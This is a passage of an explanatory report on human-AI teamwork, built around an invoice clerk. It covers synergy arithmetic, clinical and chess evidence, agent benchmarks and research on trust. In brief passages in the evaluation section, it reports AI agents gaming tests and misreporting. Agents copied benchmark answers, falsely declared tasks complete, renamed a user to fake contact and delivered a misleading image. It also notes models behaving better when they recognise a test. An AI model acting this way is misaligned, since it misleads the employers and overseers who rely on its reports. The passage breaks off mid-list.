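The team beats the machine alone only if the person fixes more errors than they introduce. Suppose the machine gets 90 of 100 invoices right. If a clerk fixes 4 of its errors but changes 5 of its right answers to wrong ones, the team gets 89 right. With only 3 such changes, the team would get 91 right.

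Synergy also requires the team to beat the person alone, so the machine must correct more of her mistakes than it leads her to make. If the machine is more accurate than she is, any team that beats the machine also beats her.

Better machines make the condition harder to meet. An agent that is right 90 times in 100 gives the clerk 10 chances to help and 90 chances to do harm. Suppose she always catches 40 per cent of its errors:

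| Right machine answers in 100 | Errors she puts right | Share of right answers she can spoil before the benefit is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 27% |
| 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 99 | 0.4 | 0.4% |

The same clerk, who changes 3 per cent of a machine's right answers to wrong ones, can greatly improve results when the machine is 60 per cent accurate, slightly improve them when it is 90 per cent accurate, and worsen them when it is 99 per cent accurate. This probably explains much of the split in the 2024 results, where adding a person improved performance when the person was better than the machine and reduced it when the machine was better.

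This score counts every mistake as equally bad, but few companies would. If the clerk's 4 fixes stop frauds of $10,000 each and her 5 errors delay honest bills by a day, the company should be happy with a score of 89. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly noted that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people who prevent rare but terrible errors even if they lower average performance.

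### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven studies of medical diagnosis. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. The figures below count individual decisions.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Machine errors put right | Right machine answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
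| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Synergy appeared in the last three, where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the machine. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team's accuracy fell between the two. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They argue that a much stronger machine can make people less willing to correct it, so the team loses the few corrections that would have made it more accurate than the machine alone.

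The four failures do not fit this explanation well, because these clinicians seldom gave in to the machine. They kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time when they had been right and the machine was wrong, but switched only 16 to 41 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and the machine was right. They did worse than the machine mostly because they ignored its good advice. Having to commit to an answer first may have made them less willing to change it. A clerk who sees the agent's recommendation before looking at the invoice might well fall into the trap as described, but these studies didn't test that.

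The figures warrant some caution because, in the knee, heart and spine studies, the number of decisions doesn't match the numbers of clinicians and cases that Campagner and colleagues report. All four failures used simulated AI, whereas two of the three successes used real systems. Seven studies are too few to tell whether that made a difference.

### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of how human-machine teams fare as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, introduced "advanced chess" in 1998, in which each player could consult a chess program, or engine. The engine would calculate and check tactics, and the person would supply judgment and long-term plans.

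"Freestyle" tournaments later let people use computers however they liked, and players called the mixed teams centaurs. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large events between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, even though engines were already better than any human player. Kasparov thought the way a team worked could matter more than its members' strength. People who coordinated several engines well could make up for being weaker at chess.

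These victories are the most famous evidence for synergy, but they don't isolate what the person added. A centaur that consulted several engines had an advantage over a single engine even before the person used any judgment.

The advantage didn't last at ordinary speeds, according to people who followed chess closely, though they offered opinions rather than measurements. Chow (2010) wrote in a mailing-list post, *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking". Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for* (2013) reported that some commentators thought people no longer helped in 90-minute games but still did in correspondence chess, where a player might have a day for each move. A former player explains on a forum page, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, that people search published opening books for mistakes and steer opponents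 into them.

The human contribution also changed while it lasted. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a comparison of tournaments for people, centaurs and engines, which found that ordinary chess skill predicted results less well once strong engines were involved. Skill at choosing, setting up and tuning the engines began to matter instead. They conclude that as machines improve, people can become valuable for a different part of the job. But machines can take over that part too. The human partner's main job had often been to choose between engines that disagreed, and Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reported that a program now did this.

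Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the job of choosing between two chess engines' moves, without any people. They paired Maia, an engine that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. If the two proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. A win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia averaged 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. The pair averaged 0.54 with a manager that had learned from results which partner to trust in which positions. With a manager that was an expert at chess, the pair averaged only 0.50, and making that manager much stronger barely helped.

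The researchers then gave Maia stronger and stronger partners. The pair still beat Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither manager produced any synergy at the two larger gaps. An "oracle" that could play each proposal forward against the actual opponent still found large gains. So the weaker partner still had some better moves to offer, but no manager that could play in a real game could identify them. Similarly, a clerk who corrects a very good agent may have information the agent lacks but be unable to tell when it matters.

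### Dividing the job

The clerk would need less of that skill if she and the agent did different parts of the job. In most of the decision experiments from the 2024 synthesis, the person and the machine each produced a complete answer and the person chose between them, so the person had to judge a machine that might be better at the task. With a fixed division of work, the two don't answer the same question, so nobody has to settle a disagreement between them.

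Imagine that paying an invoice correctly takes two steps, reading it accurately and finding out from the supplier whether the goods were damaged. Suppose success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the other:

| | Reading | Finding out about damage | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 99% | 70% | 69% |
| Clerk alone | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Agent reads, clerk asks | 99% | 95% | 94% |

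The divided team does much better than either the clerk or the agent alone, even though the clerk never corrects the agent. The gain depends on each being better than the other at something, as Fitts assumed in his list. If the agent became 97 per cent reliable at asking suppliers about damage, it would get both steps right 96 per cent of the time on its own and do better than the team.

There is little direct evidence for this approach. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 synthesis assigned people and machines separate parts in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a margin of error running from a substantial loss to a large gain. The 2026 result points the same way, but researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks where people obviously had something to offer. Dividing the work also requires coordination, which Johnson and colleagues thought engineers tended to forget.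 For example, if the agent misreads the supplier's name, the clerk will call the wrong company.

### Too little chance to learn

People might get much better at working with a machine if experiments gave them longer to practise. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked how much chance participants had to learn in the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis. The typical experiment was one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback about the right answers, which makes it hard to learn a machine's weaknesses. They also found that all 370 effects came from laboratory or online experiments, none from a real workplace.

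Ten of the 74 studies did tell participants the right answers in at least some conditions:

| Condition | Effects | Average *g* against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps when people can find out whether they should have believed it. Without that feedback, a fluent explanation may persuade them to accept a wrong answer. This could be part of the reason explanations seemed useless in the original synthesis, where most participants who received them never learned whether their answers were right.

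The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The two positive averages were also compatible with no synergy, and one of them was based on only 24 effects.

Learning may also help people match a machine's performance without helping them exceed it. In three studies with detailed records, participants learned to follow a machine that was better than they were, as long as they had useful signals to go on. Someone who learned to follow it every time would stop overruling its right answers but also stop correcting its errors, so the team would score the same as the machine. For the team to do better than the machine, she has to learn where the machine fails.

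People can sometimes learn enough from a machine to do better on their own. In an experiment that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, four leading grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a chess engine far stronger than any person, and then performed better. That is good evidence of augmentation, but a grandmaster who has learned from AlphaZero may still be unable to improve on its moves.

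Many jobs also give worse feedback than an experiment could. A clerk who wrongly holds a payment may hear from the supplier within days. If she approves a clever fraud, she may not find out for months, or ever.

### A study that could settle it

A company could answer this question for its own invoice processing, though no single experiment could answer it for every job. The company would need a large set of real invoices and an independent way to establish the right answers. It would then randomly assign the invoices to five arrangements: clerks alone, the newest agent alone, clerks who see the agent's recommendation and make the decision, clerks and the agent doing separate parts, and the agent with a second agent checking it. The last arrangement is included because the best alternative to a clerk as a checker may be another machine, as it was in chess.

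A random half of the clerks who work with the agent would learn the correct answer soon after each case. The trial would have to run for months so that the clerks had time to discover the agent's habits. The company would record how many errors each team corrected, how many correct answers it overturned, what those mistakes cost, and how long the work took.

The company would also need far more cases than most experiments use. Suppose clerks really do fix 4 errors and spoil 3 right answers in every 100 invoices. By the usual calculation for paired results, the company would need about 5,500 invoices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement from 90 to 91 per cent accuracy. In practice it would need more, because one clerk's decisions tend to resemble one another. And it would have to repeat the trial whenever it bought a better agent, since the same clerks could lower the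 accuracy of an agent that was right 99 times in 100.

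## How a machine colleague's work is evaluated

A company hiring an invoice clerk would look at her past work, perhaps set her a test, and watch her work for a few months. It could judge an agent in much the same way. It would list what the role involves, decide how well each part must be done and how serious a mistake would be, try the agent on real examples, and then monitor it on the job. Published tests mostly help with the trial on examples, and they cover some qualities of a good colleague, such as knowing the job, much better than others.

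### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval test measures how often experts think a machine's work is at least as good as a professional's. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience used their own work to create its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

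For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the machine's product with the professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. That score is now out of date because AI companies have since released several generations of stronger models.

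Work that loses in this test can still be useful. When additional experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. About 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23 per cent of ratings, they preferred the machine's version. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

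Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the machine once, reviewing the result, and doing the job herself if it wasn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the machine's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert needs without help, and *w* the chance that the machine's work is good enough. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes and *w* was 39 per cent, so the expected time was 360 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert before counting review and repairs, but using it made her only 1.12 times as fast once they were included.

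On these averages, a machine has to succeed about 28 per cent of the time before it saves any time. The older GPT-4o, at 12.5 per cent, would have slowed the expert down. The formula assumes that she always recognises bad work, and it leaves out the damage a catastrophic mistake could do. But it underrates the machine by treating every rejected draft as worthless, when an expert could often correct one.

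### Projects a client would accept

GDPval's tasks take a professional about a day. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 whole projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. Most came from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects had taken 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the score is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so a nearly finished building plan scores the same as an empty file.

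When the index launched, the best agent's pass rate was 2.5 per cent. Some failures were obvious, such as an 8-second video for a client who wanted 8 minutes. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the data company Scale AI, put the record at 15.8 per cent in July 2026 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November it was 41.3 per cent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

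| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The second-best model in November, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 21.3 per cent, so an employer's results would depend heavily on which model it bought.

Better models explain only part of the rise in scores. At launch, testers spent at most $30 on each project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also gave agents up to 24 hours, more professional software, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the money ran out. An employer could do all this too, so the higher scores are fair, but they measure the model together with the resources it was given.

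The judges agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time at launch, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3 per cent of projects would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. Judges at launch spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project, which is plenty for an 8-second video but may be too little to find a subtle error in a floor plan.

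### Simulated offices

Office workers often have to ask colleagues for information that a freelancer would find in the project brief. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent in a simulated software company with its own file storage, task tracker and chat system. Language models play the staff, each with a name, a role and certain knowledge. The 175 tasks cover areas such as programming, finance and personnel, and some require the agent to get information from these colleagues.

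Each task has checkpoints worth points, such as finding the right file or asking the right person. Half the credit depends on the share of points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it completes everything:

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ if the task is complete

An agent that earns six of eight points therefore scores 37.5 per cent on that task instead of 75. This makes sense for office work, where an unfinished task, such as a tax return that is three-quarters done, is worth less than the share completed.

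In a revised version of the paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks and scored 39.3 per cent with partial credit. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom to introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, and the agent declared the task finished without contacting her.

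AnotherWrapper's comparison page, *The Agent Company* (2026), showed a top score of 52.4 per cent in October 2026. It listed only nine models, and the leader, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, was far from the strongest AI system available by then, so the score is weak evidence of what current agents can do. Xu and colleagues also had no human workers attempt the tasks, so nobody knows how a competent employee would score.

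### Time horizons

METR, which tests advanced AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. The AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50 per cent chance of success. This length is the time a skilled person takes, and the AI system may finish much sooner.

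The horizon for 80 per cent success is much shorter because the curve falls gradually. Suppose that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

*h* ÷ (*h* + *t*)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. If *h* is 16 hours, this simplified curve gives:

| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
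| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

A flatter curve would spread these lengths even further apart. Researchers prefer the 50 per cent point because they can estimate it most precisely from the data. The 80 per cent figure, or a stricter one, is more useful to an employer, because when a worker fails half her assignments, someone else has to find out which ones she failed.

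In May 2026, METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR said that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Testers need enough tasks that a model fails about half the time, and most of METR's are now too easy for the strongest models.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for agents. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes a drawing that takes an artist hours. On GDPval, however, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours. The company couldn't assume that an agent with a 16-hour horizon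 in programming could handle a 10-minute phone call with a supplier.

### What a colleague does between tasks

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expected machines with higher scores to be more useful, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that a machine could take over a whole profession. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client.

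These tests miss handovers, among other things. In CompanyBench, a simulated-company test by the AI company Turing, agents often worked out the right number but skipped the messages and task updates that their instructions required. They would have passed a test that checked only the number. If an agent did this at the invoice desk, the clerk might never learn that a payment was ready.

A human colleague who was unsure would ask, but GDPval gives a model nobody to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the test's requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

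Agents are also poor at reporting their own mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that they tended to be too optimistic about their work, so it added the critic. An agent in Xu and colleagues' office couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

A company could test for all this by planting difficult cases. It might mix 20 invoices with missing delivery records into 200 complete ones and count how often the agent asked about each kind. An agent that asked about all 220 would catch every gap but would be useless, because the clerk would still have to look at every invoice. The company could also revoke the agent's access to the mailbox halfway through a job, then check whether it told anyone and whether the clerk could carry on from its notes.

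### Measuring the whole team

An agent can do well on its own tasks and still make everyone else's work harder. Suppose it saves a clerk 3 minutes on each of 300 invoices, or 15 hours a month. It also asks her 60 questions that take 5 minutes each to answer, and makes 20 mistakes that take other staff 40 minutes each to sort out. The questions and mistakes take up more than 18 hours, so the company loses time even though the agent gets 93 per cent of the invoices right.

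What to measure depends on how the team's members rely on one another. Hughes and Habli use four types of interdependence from research on human teams, which suggest different measures at the invoice desk:

| Type | At the invoice desk | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled: members contribute separately | Clerk and agent each process their own invoices | Total invoices paid correctly |
| Sequential: one must finish before the next starts | The agent matches invoices, then the clerk pays them | Waiting time, and errors passed to the clerk |
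| Reciprocal: two members go back and forth | Clerk and agent settle a dispute | Rounds needed, and time to agreement |
| Intensive: everyone works together at once | Clerk, director and agent investigate a suspected fraud | Money recovered, and how quickly |

A machine colleague's weakness may not be visible in the team's final result. In the drone experiment, the synthetic pilot's weakness showed up in the figures for individual targets but not in the overall results. Researchers could attribute this weakness to the pilot with some confidence because the crews differed mainly in who was flying. A company could make a similar comparison by giving similar teams different agents, or by leaving some teams without one.

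### Reviewing an agent on the job

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models as if they were applying to work there. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave them tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked them by the standards Epoch sets for people. In October, the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including two newer ones that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee.

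Epoch's 65 per cent and the Remote Labor Index's 41.3 per cent aren't directly comparable because Epoch gave marks for parts of a task, whereas the index counts finished projects. A report could earn 65 per cent of the marks and still need so much revision that an employee would rather start again.

Once an agent is working, reviewers see only some of what it does. In *When the AI agent joins the org chart*, Brodsky describes how his employer, IBM, uses agents to match CVs to job descriptions, draw up shortlists and check contracts for compliance risks. People make the final decisions, but a manager would have to read some of the rejected CVs as well as the shortlist to find a good candidate the agent left out. In another IBM project, agents compared thousands of policy documents in hours instead of weeks, and analysts reviewed the results. Brodsky gives the time saved but not the error rate,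 which a manager would also need to evaluate the agents' work.

Sorting parts is easier to score. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens in the other 4 per cent of cases. A worker can deal with parts the robot sets aside because it can't identify them, but a part put in the wrong bin may go unnoticed until it doesn't fit.

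Software companies can also track work after accepting it. The company that He and colleagues studied could check how often developers later undid a change. An invoice department could count duplicate payments and supplier complaints, though these would take a few months to appear.

### When the score itself is wrong

Some test items are unfair. Experts judged that about 8 per cent of the tasks in GDPval's smaller set gave too little information, so a machine could lose marks for a reasonable guess. Other items are too easy to cheat on. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* notes that agents taking Senior SWE-bench, a programming test, had repeatedly copied the answers from newer public releases of the same software. Snorkel removed five tasks from the score.

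The way testers count cheating can change an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, five of them by copying. It scores 50 per cent if the copied answers count as passes, 45 per cent if they count as failures, and 47 per cent if the testers drop those five tasks. The top three models on Senior SWE-bench are only 2 to 3 points apart, so a different rule might change their order. An employer might not object to an agent copying a fix that its programmers could legally use, but it would want to know whether the agent could solve a problem that nobody had solved yet.

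AI judges can miss cheating that a person would catch. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude, malformed 3D model that couldn't have produced the picture. The Center for AI Safety says that catching this requires opening the model in the right software, which AI judges still do unreliably. Its AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 per cent, while human judges gave it 6.25 per cent. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a company choose between two agents, but not decide whether either was good enough.

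An AI system might also recognise a test and behave better than it would at work. Tests often contain plenty of clues. For example, agents on the Remote Labor Index receive instructions about which file formats the evaluation platform can display, and those in TheAgentCompany work for a company of that name. More realistic tests would help, but once an agent is working, it is simpler for a company to mix old invoices with known answers into the ordinary queue, where they look like all the others.

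### A 90 per cent pass rate over ten steps

Suppose an agent passes 90 per cent of a test's tasks, and the company wants it to do a job with ten steps of similar difficulty. Each step depends on the one before, so one uncorrected failure spoils the result. If failures are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The agent would complete the job only about 35 per cent of the time. To complete it 90 per cent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99 per cent of the time.

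Checking and retrying can close much of this gap. Suppose someone checks each step, never rejects good work, and gives the agent one more try whenever she finds a failure:

| Check | One step right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Finds half of the failures | 94.5% | 57% |
| Finds 80% of the failures | 97.2% | 75% |
| Finds every failure | 99% | 90% |

Checking only at the end is much less effective. Even if the checker found every failed job and had the agent redo it from the start, only 58 per cent of jobs would be right after the second attempt, because the agent would have to repeat all ten steps without an error.

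Checking takes time, however. In GDPval, reviewing a piece of work took about 27 per cent as long as doing it. If the same ratio held here, checking all ten steps and any second attempts would take a person about as long as doing three of the steps herself. The company would probably still save time, but much less than one would expect from the agent's speed.

Failures often aren't independent. If the agent gets 98 per cent of steps right on ordinary jobs and 82 per cent on unusual ones, and half the jobs are unusual, its average is still 90 per cent. It would then complete about 48 per cent of jobs instead of 35, because more of its failures would fall in the same jobs. But retrying is less useful when failures share a cause. An agent that has misunderstood which supplier the clerk means may make the same mistake on its second try, and a checker built on the same model may approve the mistake.

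## When people trust a machine colleague, and when they should

Even if a company tests an agent for months, the clerk who works beside it still has to decide whether to accept each invoice it processes. If she trusts it, she will check less, which saves time when the agent is right but can lose the company money when it is wrong.

Many researchers use the definition in John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain of the result and stands to lose by it. The agent could be a colleague, an autopilot or an AI system. A clerk who could cancel any payment at no cost would hardly need to trust the software that made it.

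Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. A clerk with 300 payments to approve in an hour may rely on an agent she doubts, while someone else may trust an agent and avoid using it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers took less advice from an AI system because they expected an HR manager to mark them down for taking it. They had reason to expect this, since the same workers, when they played the HR manager, penalised a person more for following three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

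HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026) reports a similar penalty. People acting as supervisors could accept a worker's report of the hours spent on a job or ask for proof. Workers who had done the job themselves had a 68 per cent chance of being believed, compared with 24 per cent for those who had used AI. So if clerks avoid an agent, the company should find out whether they distrust the agent or their boss.

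Lee and See wanted people's trust in a machine to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do, and to vary with the task. An agent might read printed invoices almost perfectly and handle disputes badly, so a clerk who trusted it moderately with both would trust it too little with invoices and too much with disputes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a worker who saves effort by delegating while the company bears the cost of mistakes. She delegates too much, and the problem gets worse the more unevenly the machine performs across tasks. But if she delegates only tasks she knows are safe, she may never discover that the machine has improved at the others.

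### Two measures

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured whether people rely on a machine at the right moments. A person answers alone, sees the machine's answer, and then decides. The researchers looked only at cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the machine's right answer after getting it wrong themselves.
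- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their own right answer when the machine is wrong.

Suppose a clerk judges 200 invoices this way:

| Clerk's first answer | Agent's answer | Invoices | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 per cent, so she rejected a quarter of the good advice she needed (under-reliance). Her relative self-reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60 per cent, so she gave up 40 per cent of the right answers the agent disagreed with (over-reliance). She finished with 162 right answers, compared with 140 on her own and 160 for the agent, which narrowly meets the accuracy condition for synergy.

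Neither measure means much alone. A clerk who always obeyed the agent would score 100 and 0 per cent, and one who always ignored it would score 0 and 100. One who obeyed at random on 30 per cent of disagreements would score about 30 and 70. Each pair of scores adds up to 100, so our clerk's total of 135 shows that she could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

By these measures, the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' four failed teams had high self-reliance and low AI reliance.

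A company would need many cases to use the measures. The third row has only 20 invoices, so the clerk's true self-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 80 per cent. The measures also require her to answer first, which she doesn't do when an agent works overnight and hands her a finished batch. In that case, the company could plant errors in the batch and count how many she finds.

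### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast things such as how well business students would do. Participants could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

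In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore had people estimate, for example, a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. Everyone got the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

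Someone who guesses 70 kilograms, is advised 80 and settles on 75 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave more weight to advice when they believed an algorithm had produced it.

The results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail. In the aversion experiments, too, people who hadn't watched the model perform were much more willing to use it than those who had. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their accuracy suffered.

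Staff might therefore trust a new invoice agent too much in its first week and too little after its first obvious blunder. A clerk with 20 years' experience might never trust it much. The company could reduce both problems by telling staff at the start how often the agent fails and on which invoices, so that the first mistake doesn't surprise them.

### Fluency, confidence and explanations

The older experiments mostly gave people a number or a category. A language model also gives well-written reasons, and readers may take the good writing as a sign of accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated less when the researchers reworded the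 explanations to reflect the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it had calculated.

An AI system can be more helpful when it expresses doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

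An agent's stated confidence is useful only if it rises and falls with its accuracy, which can be established only by checking its answers against known ones. An agent that doubted every invoice would be no more useful than one that never expressed doubt. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that companies give a system more authority when outside checks show that its forecasts are improving, and almost no extra authority just for reporting more confidence. This is a proposed rule, so it doesn't show how managers behave.

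Explanations only sometimes help people judge when to trust a machine. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits Berger and colleagues' suggestion that explanations help when people can check them.

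Even an accurate quotation can mislead people about what a recommendation is based on. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) studied AI systems that analyse companies' financial filings. A user who sees one of these systems quote a loan condition word for word from a hundred-page document will reasonably assume that its recommendation takes the condition into account, but it may not. The invoice agent might correctly quote a delivery note for 40 boxes and still recommend paying for 50. A company could test for this by changing the number on the note and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

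### After a mistake

Trust can fall quickly and recover slowly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few confident but wrong answers damaged people's trust and their results, and recovery was very slow.

It can be rational for trust to recover slowly after a mistake. Suppose the clerk thinks her agent is equally likely to be a good one, right 99 times in 100, or a mediocre one, right 90 times in 100. A mistake is ten times as likely from the mediocre agent, so after seeing one she should think the mediocre agent ten times as likely as the good one. Each right answer is only 1.1 times as likely from the good agent, so she would need about 24 in a row to get back to even odds (1.1²⁴ is roughly 10).

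In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had a robot co-worker make repeated mistakes and respond with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy, and denials worked worst. The clerk can't judge from an agent's promise to be more careful whether it will handle next week's invoices correctly. If the company's programmers have fixed the fault, they could show her the agent's results on 50 invoices of the kind it got wrong.

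Giving people some control over the result can also keep them from abandoning a useful machine. In a follow-up to their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This control doesn't necessarily improve their judgment, though, because they can make a good forecast worse.

### An AI employee called ALEX-3

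An employer can also change how people treat a machine by giving it a job title. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers and executives in finance and human resources. Of these, 31 per cent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Large companies were more likely to do so. The paper's example is an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which handles invoices, has a job description and gets monthly performance reviews, but can't release a payment without a manager's approval.

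About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment. They had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions containing planted errors. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, with one of three descriptions:

- The manager had used an AI tool to draft them.
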